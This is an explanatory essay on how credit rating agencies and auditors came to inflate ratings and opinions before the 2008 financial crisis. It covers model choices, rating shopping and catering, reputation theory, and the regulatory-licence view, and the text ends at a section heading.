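The agencies' models relied mainly on data from traditional mortgages and from years of rising house prices. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model from 2002 to 2006. Until December 2006 it rated subprime pools by comparing them with subprime pools it had already rated, a method that would repeat any earlier mistake. S&P bought data on about 640,000 loans in 2002 and 2.9 million in 2005, but used neither set in its model before 2006.

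Frank Raiter ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005. According to Risk.net's *Rating agencies "sold their souls"* (2008), he testified that S&P had developed a better model in 2001 and a more accurate one still in 2003, but had shelved both. S&P already rated about 92 percent of the market, he said, and a better model would not have added to its revenue. Raiter had not voiced these concerns in November 2003, when he was still at S&P and praised its ratings to Congress as objective and effective. His later account does fit an e-mail of March 2005, in which his colleague Frank Parisi wrote that S&P could have released a new model months earlier if it had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share." (Alt-A loans required little or no proof of income.)

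S&P also had a stricter CDO model nearly ready in the summer of 2005, but took more than a year to introduce it. Its managers could not agree on what to do about the CDOs they had already rated, many of which might fail the new test. Bankers at Citigroup and Morgan Stanley who had deals under way pressed for exemptions.

In July 2006 S&P began to require 40 percent more protection against losses in new subprime pools. Moody's raised its requirement by about 30 percent between 2003 and 2006. Neither agency applied its new model to the securities it had already rated, although many contained the same kinds of loans. Both told the subcommittee that borrowers' actual payments were a better guide than a model. But many of the loans were less than a year old, and prompt payment while house prices were rising was a poor guide to what borrowers would do when prices fell. An S&P manager had given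 other reasons in an October 2005 e-mail, writing that S&P lacked the staff and models to redo old ratings and that changing many at once could disrupt the market. Several of his colleagues confirmed these reasons in interviews.

The subcommittee's Democratic chairman and senior Republican jointly concluded that by 2006 both agencies knew their ratings were inaccurate. The stricter models are good evidence that the agencies doubted the old ones, but they do not prove that anyone expected losses as large as those that followed.

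Moody's and S&P were both short of staff. In 1999 Moody's had seven lawyers for 40 to 60 CDOs a year. In 2006 it had about 12 for more than 600, or roughly 50 each. By 2007 it had 26 people monitoring more than 13,000 CDO securities. In 2004 an S&P manager calculated that the mortgage group would be short of people even if every analyst worked 60 hours a week. In February 2007 Ernestine Warner, who was responsible for monitoring S&P's existing mortgage ratings, reported that a colleague did not expect those ratings to last the year. She added, "We do not have the resources to support what we are doing now."

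Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, testified that the market had grown faster than the firm could hire. That may be partly true, but Moody's could afford more analysts. Egan, who ran a small rival agency paid by investors, put Moody's operating profit in 2006 at almost 62 percent of revenue.

### Adjustments beyond the model

E-mails can show that analysts felt pressure, but not how often it changed a rating. To study that question, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared an agency's ratings with the results of its own model. They examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three big agencies, which they did not name. About 40 percent of the CDOs held mainly mortgage-backed securities, and a slightly larger share held corporate loans.

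According to the 2009 version of the paper, the model supported a AAA rating for about 63 percent of a CDO on average, but about 75 percent received one. The agency adjusted the AAA share upward in 84 percent of cases, and by the most where the model was least favourable. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest scores, the model allowed 42.6 percent at AAA and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth with the highest scores, the agency added almost nothing. CDOs of very different quality therefore ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

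The agencies had always said that their committees used judgment as well as models. An analyst might reasonably allow for an experienced manager or an insurance policy that the model left out. Griffin and Tang found that such features did not explain the adjustments. The CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later. One would expect the opposite if the analysts had noticed strengths that the model missed.

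They also found that before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA. After correcting for both departures, they calculated that the average AAA tranche had enough protection only for a BBB rating. In the 2009 version, they valued the difference at about $86 billion across the sample.

These figures do not show the agency's motive, since analysts might have drifted towards familiar tranche sizes without thinking about fees. However, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This suggests rating catering, in which an agency loosens its judgment to win or keep a client, as well as rating shopping, in which the client collects several opinions and uses only the most favourable.

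### The downgrades

House prices peaked in 2006, and by January 2007 nearly 10 percent of subprime borrowers were behind on their payments. The agencies kept issuing AAA ratings. In the first week of July 2007, S&P issued more than 1,500 new ratings on mortgage securities, almost as many as in an average month that spring.

On 10 July 2007, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, S&P announced that it might downgrade 612 subprime securities with an original value of $7.35 billion. It cut 498 of them two days later. Moody's also acted against 399 securities on 10 July, and in October it downgraded more than 270 CDO securities originally worth $10 billion. On 30 January 2008 S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 8,200 mortgage and CDO securities with an original value of about $534 billion. By April the three agencies had cut or placed under review 38,000 subprime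 bonds, according to a Bloomberg count that Senator Christopher Dodd cited in *Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets* (Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, 2010).

The mass downgrades forced investors who could hold only investment-grade debt to sell, and the market for subprime securities collapsed. The subcommittee regarded the downgrades as perhaps the immediate trigger of the financial crisis. The borrowers would have defaulted anyway, but if the agencies had started to cut their ratings in 2006, investors would have had more time to react and might have bought fewer of the last and worst securities.

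The table gives the percentage of mortgage securities originally rated AAA that had been downgraded below investment grade by February 2010. Prime loans are loans to borrowers with good credit.

| Year issued | Subprime | Prime, fixed-rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 11 | 3 |
| 2005 | 53 | 39 |
| 2006 | 93 | 81 |
| 2007 | 91 | 92 |

Among the 2007 securities, those backed by prime loans did as badly as the subprime ones, so the agencies' mistakes went beyond misjudging a few bad lenders. The fall in house prices hit all kinds of pools at once, as in the bad year of the example above. CDOs also fared badly, and Griffin and Tang found that only 36.9 percent of the AAA ratings in their sample were still intact by the end of July 2009. But a downgrade is only a revised opinion, and investors in a junk-rated senior tranche might still recover most of their money.

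### The agencies' answer

The heads of the three agencies defended themselves before the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform on 22 October 2008 (*Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*, 2009). S&P's president, Deven Sharma, said "virtually no one" had anticipated what was happening. He also pointed out that the SEC had examined S&P and found no evidence that it had compromised its standards to please issuers. McDaniel said Moody's had been publishing warnings about mortgages since July 2003 and had tightened its assumptions. At other times the agencies blamed fraud by lenders and borrowers.

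Sharma's point about the SEC deserves some weight. Griffin and Tang noted that the examiners had reviewed more than two million e-mails and found evidence of mishandling mainly in a few embarrassing ones. In the best known exchange, from April 2007, an S&P analyst said of a deal, "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it." Congressional investigators naturally quoted the most damaging messages, and the analyst's cynical joke does not prove that any rating was wrong.

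His claim about foresight is weaker. In September 2006 an S&P employee wrote that he would love to publish the loss figures his colleague was seeing, but that they might be "too much of a powder keg." McDaniel's warnings also leave unexplained why Moody's gave so many AAA ratings to securities whose risks it had described. In November 2007 Fitch examined 45 high-risk subprime loans and found signs of fraud or misrepresentation in almost every file. It could have made such a small check years earlier.

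Within Moody's, executives blamed competition. McDaniel told a staff meeting in September 2007 that Fitch and S&P "went nuts" in 2004 and 2005 and rated everything investment grade. He said Moody's had refused to rate some of the lower tranches and had tried to alert the market, but no one cared. A confidential memo from the following month, which the House committee attributed to McDaniel and the Senate subcommittee to his chief credit officer, included the line "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends." Issuers wanted high ratings, and investors who already owned the securities did not want downgrades. Moody's had an interest in blaming its rivals, and it had rated many bad securities itself. But S&P's e-mails about lost deals support much of this account, and if McDaniel was right about the lower tranches, one agency did object at the time and the banks went to other agencies.

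## The view that rivalry and reputation keep experts honest

If Moody's lost business by being strict, competition did the opposite of what many economists, judges and regulators expected. They believed that an expert's opinion sells only because people trust it, so a dishonest firm would lose clients to a rival with a better reputation.

### Why honesty should pay

Issuers pay for ratings because investors accept a lower interest rate on debt that a trusted agency has rated highly. If the furniture maker would have to pay 7 percent on its $300 million bond without a rating and 6.5 percent with a good one, the rating saves it $1.5 million a year. *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) puts the typical fee at 0.04 to 0.05 percent of the bond's value, or $120,000 to $150,000 here. If investors stopped trusting the agency, they would demand 7 percent again, and the company would have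 little reason to pay for its ratings.

The agencies relied on this argument when critics raised the conflict of interest in the issuer-pays model. In August 2007, seven weeks after the first mass downgrades, Vickie Tillman of S&P called reputation and integrity the firm's "most valuable long-term assets." Lynch (2009), who quotes her in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*, disagrees, but he shows that many scholars without a stake in the industry had said much the same. The economists Richard Cantor and Frank Packer, for instance, wrote that the agencies had an "overriding incentive" to keep a reputation for accuracy.

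The argument also requires honest sellers to earn more than their costs, as the economist Carl Shapiro explained in 1983. A seller can always raise its profits for a while by cutting quality, because its costs fall at once and buyers notice only later. To stay honest, it must have future profits to lose. McLennan and Park present a similar model of auditing in *The Market for Liars*, in which auditors with a good reputation refuse bribes and earn higher fees.

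### Why large audit firms have more to lose

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, used similar reasoning to argue that a large audit firm should be harder to corrupt than a small one. The first audit of a company is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the business and its records work. Later audits cost less, and the company would also face costs if it changed auditors. The existing auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than each later audit costs, a surplus economists call a quasi-rent.

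The surplus gives the client some power, since the client can take it away by dismissing the auditor. But an auditor with many clients earns a surplus on each, and it may lose many of those surpluses if people learn that it gave in to one client. DeAngelo compared the surpluses from the other clients to collateral that the auditor forfeits if it cheats. An auditor with more clients has posted more collateral, so outsiders have more reason to trust it.

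A federal appeals court used a version of this argument nine years later. Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, had nearly failed in the 1980s, and taxpayers had put in about $2 billion to keep it going. Rocco and Louise DiLeo, who had bought its securities, sued its auditor, Ernst & Whinney (by then part of Ernst & Young), alleging that the auditor knew the bank had set aside too little for bad loans. Easterbrook (1990) wrote the opinion in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* upholding the dismissal of the suit. He noted that the complaint did not name any loan that the auditor should have caught.

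Easterbrook also doubted that the auditor had any motive to join in a client's fraud. *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards* (Rothenberg, 2016) quotes a passage in which he called an accountant's reputation for honesty its "greatest asset". He argued that two years of audit fees were far less than the firm would lose if people thought it would hide a client's fraud. He accepted that the partners on the audit might have different interests from the firm's, but he thought it would have been "irrational" for them to join in, because they would have shared none of the gains and borne much of the damages.

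This argument was based on incentives, and the suit ended before anyone could test it against what the auditors had known. The comparison is also incomplete, because an auditor can profit from overlooking a client's fraud by keeping the client, even without a share of the proceeds.

### When leniency pays

The reputation argument comes down to a comparison. Leniency pays a firm when

*gain from pleasing the client > chance of exposure × loss if exposed*

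Suppose an audit firm has 500 clients, each paying $10 million a year, and one of them threatens to leave unless the firm approves some doubtful accounts. Refusing would cost the firm $10 million a year. If it gives in and the public finds out, half of its other clients leave, costing it about $2.5 billion a year. Giving in then pays only if the chance of exposure is below 10 ÷ 2,500, or 0.4 percent.

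As DeAngelo argued, a small firm has much less at stake. A firm with 11 such clients would lose $50 million a year if half of the other ten left, so leniency would be profitable whenever the chance of exposure was below 20 percent.

Andersen earned about half a percent of its revenue from Enron but stood to lose its whole business if it was caught going easy on Enron, so leniency made sense only if the chance of exposure was below about one in 200.

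### What the calculation leaves out

A firm's partners and local offices do not share its gains and losses equally. If a client that threatens to leave provides 40 percent of one partner's income, and exposure would end that partner's career, the partner gains from leniency whenever the chance of exposure is below 40 percent. That threshold is a hundred times higher than the large firm's. The firm can reduce the gap by having specialists review the partner's decisions, but only if the partner can't overrule them. At Andersen, the Houston team overruled the specialists.

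Philip Laskawy, who had recently retired as chairman of Ernst & Young, thought partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee, because the firm's reputation mattered too much (Knowledge at Wharton, *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms*). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but some evidence supports him. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite two earlier studies which found that auditors report more conservatively when a client is large relative to the local office. Perhaps auditors most fear the failure of their office's biggest client. These are average results, though, so an occasional office may still give in to a large client.

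Exposure may also take years. If the firm discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a loss that begins in seven years counts for about half as much as one that begins today. That would raise the large firm's threshold only from 0.4 to 0.8 percent, so delay by itself is a weak reason for a firm to be lenient. Delay matters more to employees, who may have collected their bonuses and left before the loss begins. Lynch quotes a December 2006 e-mail in which a manager in one agency's CDO group hoped, with a winking face, that they would all be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters."

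The chance of exposure may already be low, since investors have little evidence of how accurate ratings are. Firms also seldom face a single choice between honesty and fraud, as Lynch's analysis implies. They decide whether to make one more small concession, which may win a deal today while adding almost nothing to the chance of exposure. Over time, these concessions can take an agency far from its original standards.

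The size of the loss depends on how rivals have behaved. In the example, half of the large firm's clients leave because they can find a more trustworthy auditor. If every large firm had been equally lenient and the public found out about all of them at once, clients would have little reason to move. If only one in 50 left, the firm would lose about $100 million a year instead of $2.5 billion, and leniency would be profitable as long as the chance of exposure was below 10 percent. A firm that had stayed strict could attract the others' clients after a scandal, but it would first have to survive years of losing business to its lenient rivals.

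Reputation is a weaker check on rating agencies during a boom. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* models an agency whose reputation is worth more at some times than at others. When the economy is strong, fees are high and few borrowers default, so leniency brings in more money and is harder to detect. Other employers also compete for good analysts. Ratings in the model become less accurate in booms, when investors are buying the most debt.

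### More rivals as the remedy

People who believe reputation keeps agencies honest tend to blame bad ratings on a lack of alternatives, since investors can't punish an agency if they have nowhere else to go. Congress took this view after Enron. Since 1975 the SEC had given certain agencies the status of "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", and many financial rules counted only their ratings. Richard Shelby, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at a February 2005 hearing that about 150 rating firms existed worldwide but only four had the status (Senate Banking Committee, 2006). Moody's, S&P and Fitch had 95 percent of the market. Shelby described a "catch-22" in which a firm could not compete nationally without the status, and could not get the status without a national reputation.

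Even S&P's president, Kathleen Corbet, said she supported lower regulatory barriers for new agencies. She told the senators there was no evidence that payment by issuers undermined the ratings, and that ratings would "cease to be credible" if they were not independent. She also warned against giving government any role in the ratings.

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of September 2006 largely followed this approach. It replaced the SEC's informal case-by-case decisions with a formal application process, required recognised agencies to disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest, and barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings. Lynch points out that the Act left the issuer-pays model in place and did not require agencies to check the information issuers gave them. Congress was relying on investors to compare the agencies and avoid the bad ones.

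According to Jeon and Lovo, the SEC recognised seven new agencies between 2003 and 2008, five of them in 2007 and 2008. By then the established agencies had rated most of the mortgage securities that later failed, so the crisis was not a fair test of the Act.

The reasoning behind the Act has a problem, however. New rivals can increase the loss from exposure, because investors who distrust one agency can turn to another. But they also increase the gain from leniency, because an issuer that dislikes one agency's rating has more places to take its business. And if competition drives fees down towards cost, an honest agency has less future profit to protect, as Shapiro argued. DeAngelo's argument also counts against the policy. If the risk of losing other clients keeps a firm honest, dividing the market among many small firms leaves each with less to lose.

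Jeon and Lovo describe their own model of a new agency that must establish its reputation within a limited time or go out of business. Because of this pressure, investors cannot count on it to report what it finds, whereas a patient, established agency can be truthful. In other models they survey, agencies have a reputation among issuers as well as investors. Issuers may avoid an agency they expect to be strict, so a reputation for perfect honesty is not always the most profitable.

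### When reputation stops working

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models when concern for its reputation would keep a rating agency honest. The model has a single agency, which is either a type that always tells the truth or a type that does whatever earns it the most over time. Investors can't see which type it is, so they judge from past ratings and defaults. The agency's reputation is the probability they assign to its being the honest type, and the better its reputation, the more it can charge for a high rating. A project that receives a low rating doesn't go ahead and pays no fee.

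The profit-seeking type has a reason to tell the truth at first, because honesty builds its reputation and raises its future fees. Mathis and colleagues found that reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency will be too lenient. Once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate its ratings, because that is when it can earn the most by exploiting its reputation.

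A simplified example shows why the mix of income matters. Suppose an agency earns $900 million a year from ordinary bonds and could earn another $100 million from complex securities. Half of that $100 million would come from securities that don't deserve a high rating and can't be sold without one, so honesty would cost the agency $50 million. If exposure would destroy the agency, leniency risks $1 billion to gain $50 million, and it pays only if the chance of exposure is below 5 percent. Now suppose the possible income from complex securities grows to $1.8 billion, half of it again from undeserving securities. Leniency now risks $2.7 billion to gain $900 million, and it pays if the chance of exposure is below 33 percent. The possible loss is 2.7 times as large as before, but the possible gain is 18 times as large.

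The agencies' business did change in roughly this way. Lynch cites SEC figures showing that, between 2002 and 2006, one of the three big agencies increased its revenue from rating mortgage securities by nearly 250 percent and its revenue from rating CDOs by 900 percent. Mathis and colleagues found that the three agencies gave AAA ratings to a growing share of subprime securities over eight years, after allowing for other factors. This trend fits the model, but outdated data and a sincere belief in rising house prices could also have produced it.

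Cole and Cooley dispute that reputation failed. In their model, set out in *Rating Agencies*, reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay for them, although issuers can still hide ratings they dislike. They put more of the blame on regulators' reliance on ratings. Their model and the one by Mathis and colleagues rest on different assumptions, so neither can settle the matter alone. But Mathis and colleagues' assumption that an agency earns nothing from a low rating is close to how banks often paid for ratings of mortgage pools.

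Mathis and colleagues' model has only one agency, so it also shows that ratings can become inflated without any pressure from competitors. They proposed a "platform-pays" model rather than making more competition their main remedy. Under this arrangement, a central platform, rather than the issuer, would hire the agency.

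## The view that whoever chooses and pays the expert sets the standard

The platform that Mathis and colleagues proposed would take the choice of agency away from the issuer. Supporters of such proposals often argue that competition among the agencies worked, in that it gave paying customers what they wanted. Patterson (2014), in *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, points out that these customers were issuers, who wanted high ratings rather than accurate ones. He quotes the internal Moody's memo of 2007, whose author wrote that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality" by giving the work to the agency that asks for the least protection against losses.

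A client that chooses its own expert can get a flattering opinion in two ways. In rating shopping, an issuer seeks opinions from several agencies and publishes the most favorable, so the published rating can be too high even if every agency is honest. In rating catering, an agency inflates its rating to please the issuer. Making issuers disclose every opinion they sought would deal with shopping, but it would do little about catering.

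### How honest opinions add up to a biased rating

Suppose several honest agencies assess the furniture maker's bond. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. If the company asks two agencies and publishes the higher rating, that rating will be 0.56s too high on average. The table compares this practice with letting investors see every rating and take the average.

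| Opinions sought | Average error of the best one | Typical error of the average of all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00s |
| 2 | 0.56s too high | 0.71s |
| 3 | 0.85s too high | 0.58s |
| 5 | 1.16s too high | 0.45s |

Five honest agencies together know much more than one, but if the company picks which opinion to publish, investors see a more biased rating than they would with only one agency. If each agency's error has a standard deviation of one notch, a company that deserves BBB can typically show investors a BBB-plus.

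The bias is smaller when the agencies tend to make the same mistakes, because their opinions then differ less. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a mistake they all share, the higher of two opinions is on average about 0.40s too high, although both opinions still contain the shared mistake.

Investors can correct for shopping if they know how many agencies the issuer asked. If it asked three, they can subtract 0.85s from the rating and be right on average, even without seeing the other two opinions. If they don't know the number, they can only apply an average correction. For example, if half of all issuers ask one agency and half ask five, investors would subtract about 0.58s from every rating, which is too little for the shoppers and too much for the rest. Because investors would also mark down issuers that asked only one agency, those issuers would have a reason to start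 shopping too.

### Why shopping became worthwhile

Issuers had been paying for ratings since about 1970, so the payment model alone cannot explain why inflated ratings became a serious problem only in the 2000s. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) proposed that securities had become more complex. The agencies in their model are honest. They rate a simple security nearly the same, so a second rating is hardly worth buying, but their ratings of a complex security differ more, and the best one may be far above the average.

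For example, suppose a bank is selling a $1 billion CDO that will last seven years, and AAA investors accept one percentage point less interest than buyers of the next tranche. Each extra percentage point of the CDO that an agency grades AAA then saves the bank $700,000. If the agencies' estimates of the AAA share have a spread of half a percentage point, a second opinion adds 0.28 points on average, worth about $200,000, which is less than a typical CDO fee of $500,000. If the spread is five points, the second opinion is worth about $2 million. Banks often paid only for the ratings they used, which made shopping for ratings cheaper.

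Skreta and Veldkamp's explanation depends on naive investors who take the published rating at face value. Investors who understood that issuers shop for ratings would discount ratings on complex securities more heavily than ratings on simple ones, so shopping would gain issuers little. The timing of the boom supports the theory only weakly, because the agencies' income from complex securities was growing in the same years, and Mathis and colleagues emphasised that growth as the cause.

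### When two agencies serve investors worse than one

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) combines shopping and catering in one model. An investment is equally likely to be good (it never defaults) or bad (it may default). Each agency receives a private signal that is usually right, then decides what to report. The issuer sees the report and pays only if it decides to publish. An agency inflates its rating when the fee outweighs the expected loss from being caught.

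The model has two kinds of investors. Trusting investors believe any rating they see and keep their original estimate if they see none. Sophisticated investors know how the agencies and issuers make their money and interpret ratings accordingly.

Suppose each agency's signal is right 90 percent of the time and both agencies report honestly. With only one agency, the issuer publishes a good report and hides a bad one. Trusting investors who see a good rating correctly believe that the investment is 90 percent likely to be good. With two agencies, the reports conflict in 18 percent of cases, and the issuer then publishes only the good one. The two reports cancel out, so the investment has only an even chance of being good. Trusting investors still put the chance at 90 percent and buy too much. The issuer also raises its price to what they will pay, which drives away sophisticated investors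 who would have bought at a lower price.

Bolton and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, investors, issuers and agencies gain more in total with one honest agency than with two honest agencies. In an earlier version of their paper, they found that investors alone were also worse off with two. Two honest agencies are better than a single agency that inflates its ratings, but this comparison can arise only when few investors are trusting, because otherwise the two agencies would inflate their ratings too.

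The result also requires a minimum share of trusting investors, because issuers have nobody to fool if everyone is sophisticated. The main version of the model treats the loss from a ruined reputation as a fixed amount and assumes that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied, though real investors seldom can. When the economists let the loss depend on future profits in a simple two-period version, a single agency always did better.

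The problem in the model arises because issuers can choose which ratings to publish. If a regulator required issuers to buy both ratings, investors would get the full benefit of the second opinion, and neither agency would gain by inflating its rating. An upfront fee that the agency keeps whatever it reports would also remove the motive for catering to the issuer, but the issuer could still hide a bad rating unless the agency had to publish it. An agency with a guaranteed fee also has less reason to work carefully, so Bolton and colleagues thought regulators would need to check its methods too.

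### Testing shopping against catering

Griffin and colleagues reasoned that shopping and catering should have different effects in the CDO market. If issuers were shopping among agencies that kept to their standards, a CDO rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P had met both agencies' standards, whereas one with a single rating might have failed to meet the other agency's. CDOs with two ratings should then have performed better. If the agencies were catering, a second AAA rating would not indicate higher quality.

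A study of 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, with AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion, found that Moody's and S&P had both rated about 85 percent of this debt. When both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, the other did too in 96 percent of cases, measured by value. Investors seemed to value the second rating, since they accepted about 0.04 percentage points less interest on CDOs that had both. This saved the issuer of a typical CDO about $1.5 million, three times the extra rating fee.

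The CDOs with two ratings nevertheless did worse. After allowing for the type of assets, the year of issue and the interest rate at sale, Griffin and colleagues found that the odds of a formal default event were about a third as high for CDOs rated by just one of the two agencies. But CDOs with one rating made up only 11 percent of the sample, and they may have differed in ways the data did not capture. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz had earlier found that securities with two ratings did better, as one would expect if issuers shopped for ratings. However, they studied the securities inside CDOs rather than the CDOs themselves, and their data stopped in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

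For 716 of the CDOs, Griffin and colleagues also had the assumptions that each agency used in its model. The agencies' estimates of how likely the assets were to default differed by 30 percent on average, and their estimates of how closely the defaults were linked differed by 57 percent. When the researchers ran both sets of assumptions through S&P's model, the share of a CDO rated AAA differed by 6 percentage points on average.

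Honest agencies that disagree this much should rarely approve the same AAA tranche unless the bank makes it small enough to satisfy the stricter one. The tranche would then match the smaller of the two estimates, which is on average 0.56s too small. So shopping among honest agencies would have made the many CDOs that carried both ratings too safe rather than too risky.

Each agency departed from its own model to move closer to a more generous rival. When Moody's model allowed an AAA share 10 percentage points larger than S&P's did, S&P added about 7 points to its own model's result. When S&P's model allowed the larger share by the same margin, Moody's added about 3.5 points. The analysts did not discuss their assumptions with the rival agency, but a banker could tell each agency what the other would accept. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission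 that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable CDO. The banker then got the AAA ratings he wanted from another agency.

Larger adjustments by either agency predicted deeper downgrades, as Griffin and Tang had found for a single agency, so the adjustments probably did not reflect hidden strengths in the CDOs. S&P also downgraded CDOs by more than Moody's did when it had originally judged their assets to be riskier than Moody's had. After the CDOs were sold and the market turned, each agency seemed to return to its first opinion.

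One result fits the catering explanation less well. S&P's adjustments also followed Moody's when Moody's model was the stricter, although S&P then had no need to be more lenient to compete. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks usually designed their CDOs around Moody's model, and the final AAA shares were closer to that model's results. The researchers had to reconstruct those results from Moody's published method, because Moody's did not disclose them. They could not entirely rule out other explanations, but catering accounts for more of their findings than shopping does. The two are connected, since an agency has a reason to cater only if the client can go elsewhere.

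### How companies shop for auditors

A company cannot collect several audit opinions and publish the best, so to get a different one it generally has to dismiss its auditor before the report is due and guess what a new auditor will say. Accountants call this opinion shopping. ECGI's *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* explains that the SEC defines the term more broadly, to include searching for an auditor who will support a doubtful accounting treatment. In the United States, a listed company must promptly disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one, which makes opinion shopping easy to notice.

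Early American studies concluded that switching auditors to get a better opinion did not work. They compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first, and found no general improvement. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that the new auditor's opinion should instead be compared with the one the old auditor would have given that year. Suppose a failing company received a warning last year. This year its old auditor would be 90 percent likely to repeat the warning, while a new one would be 70 percent likely to give it. The company will probably receive a warning either way, so comparing the two years' opinions would probably show no improvement, even though switching reduced its chance of a warning.

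Lennox therefore estimated the opinion that each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision:

1. He used companies' finances and previous opinions to predict the chance of an unfavourable opinion, allowing new auditors to judge differently from auditors whom companies had kept.
2. For each company he calculated that chance twice, once with the old auditor and once with a new one.
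3. He tested whether companies were more likely to switch when the new auditor offered the better odds.

In British data from 1988 to 1994, companies would have received unfavourable audit opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to keep or dismiss their auditors.

Lennox's *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (2002) repeated the test on American companies from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 percent of auditor dismissals. Only about 4 percent of companies dismissed their auditors in a given year, so roughly one in 140 did so for this reason. These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, perhaps because the companies had waited to learn their auditors' opinions. Audit committees were more likely to disapprove of them, and independent members tended to leave the committees that objected. The number of dismissals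 may understate the problem, because an auditor who fears dismissal may give the company the opinion it wants and keep the job.

Lennox's method shows that companies pick the auditor likely to give the more favorable opinion, but not whether that auditor is honest. The new auditor may simply see the company differently, as in rating shopping, or may give in to pressure more easily, as in catering. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*, using American data from after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which had made independent audit committees responsible for choosing the auditor. Companies still shopped successfully for opinions. Those that switched auditors to do so later had more restatements and larger unexplained accruals than other companies, and they paid their new auditors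 more. This suggests that the new auditors were less independent, although an honest auditor might also charge a troubled client more for the extra risk.

Some switches seem more justified. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) covers American companies that moved from one office of an audit firm to another between 2000 and 2017. The companies that avoided a warning by switching more often had a low risk of bankruptcy. They tended to choose offices that gave few false warnings, and their later accounts were of higher quality. A company whose auditor is too pessimistic has a legitimate reason to seek another opinion, and investors benefit if the new opinion is more accurate.

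More competition may still make opinion shopping easier. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* applies Lennox's method to auditors' opinions on companies' safeguards against accounting errors. It finds that clients successfully shopped for clean opinions, mainly in places where audit firms competed hard for business.

### Why investors did not discount the ratings

The payment model explains why issuers wanted inflated ratings and why agencies supplied them, but it explains less well why investors kept believing the ratings. Investors knew who paid the agencies, and Moody's itself warned them about rating shopping, according to GlobalCapital's *Moody's Warns Investors On Rating Shoppers*. If investors had discounted every rating for the expected bias, issuers would have gained nothing from an inflated one.

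Investors may have lacked the information to work out the right discount. Brian Clarkson of Moody's acknowledged that shopping was common and said the market did not know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals." The agencies' adjustments were even harder to detect. Griffin and colleagues found that CDOs with larger adjustments did not pay investors higher interest, so buyers apparently did not notice the adjustments or did not care. Investors demanded extra interest on CDOs with one rating, which suggests that some of them suspected shopping. But preferring CDOs with two ratings protected them only if the agencies were independent of each other.

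An investor who can't measure a bias can still demand a higher return or refuse to buy, so ignorance of the details is only a partial excuse. Some investors seem to have been cautious. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found that mortgage securities from large issuers received more favourable ratings and later did worse, but also paid higher interest from the start. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, a few sceptics are not enough to correct the price, because they stay out of the market and the issuer sells to the trusting investors.

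That can describe the CDO market only if there were enough trusting investors to buy most of $1.8 trillion in AAA debt. Banks sold CDOs privately, mainly to professional institutions, and one would expect them to understand a conflict of interest that newspapers had reported in 1968. Bolton and colleagues suggest that some had little reason to look closely. A pension fund manager's pay may depend only slightly on how the fund's investments turn out, and regulations may allow the fund to buy only highly rated debt. Such a manager needs the AAA grade to buy the security at all, and may gain little from finding out whether the grade is accurate.

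## The view that regulation or shared error was to blame

Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, based his theory of rating agencies on buyers like that pension fund manager, who need a grade to satisfy a rule. Partnoy, a law professor, wanted to explain why the agencies had prospered since the mid-1970s although he thought their ratings had become much less informative. He concluded that they had shifted from selling information to selling regulatory licences. A rating is valuable as a licence when rules require or reward it, even if it is inaccurate.

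He compared the agencies to a private company that grades meat. As long as shoppers can ignore its grades, the company has to be accurate or lose its business. Suppose the government then allows people to buy only Grade A meat and approves just a few companies to award the grade. Shoppers can no longer ignore the grades and new graders cannot easily enter the market, so an approved company can pass meat full of fat and filler as long as the government doesn't withdraw its approval.

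Coffee (2008), another law professor, made this argument in *Turmoil in the U.S. Credit Markets*, at an April 2008 hearing of the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. He distinguished rating agencies from other "gatekeepers" that investors rely on, such as auditors. He said the agencies could make money "even if no one trusts their ratings", because institutional investors could not buy debt without them.

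### How a rule turns a grade into money

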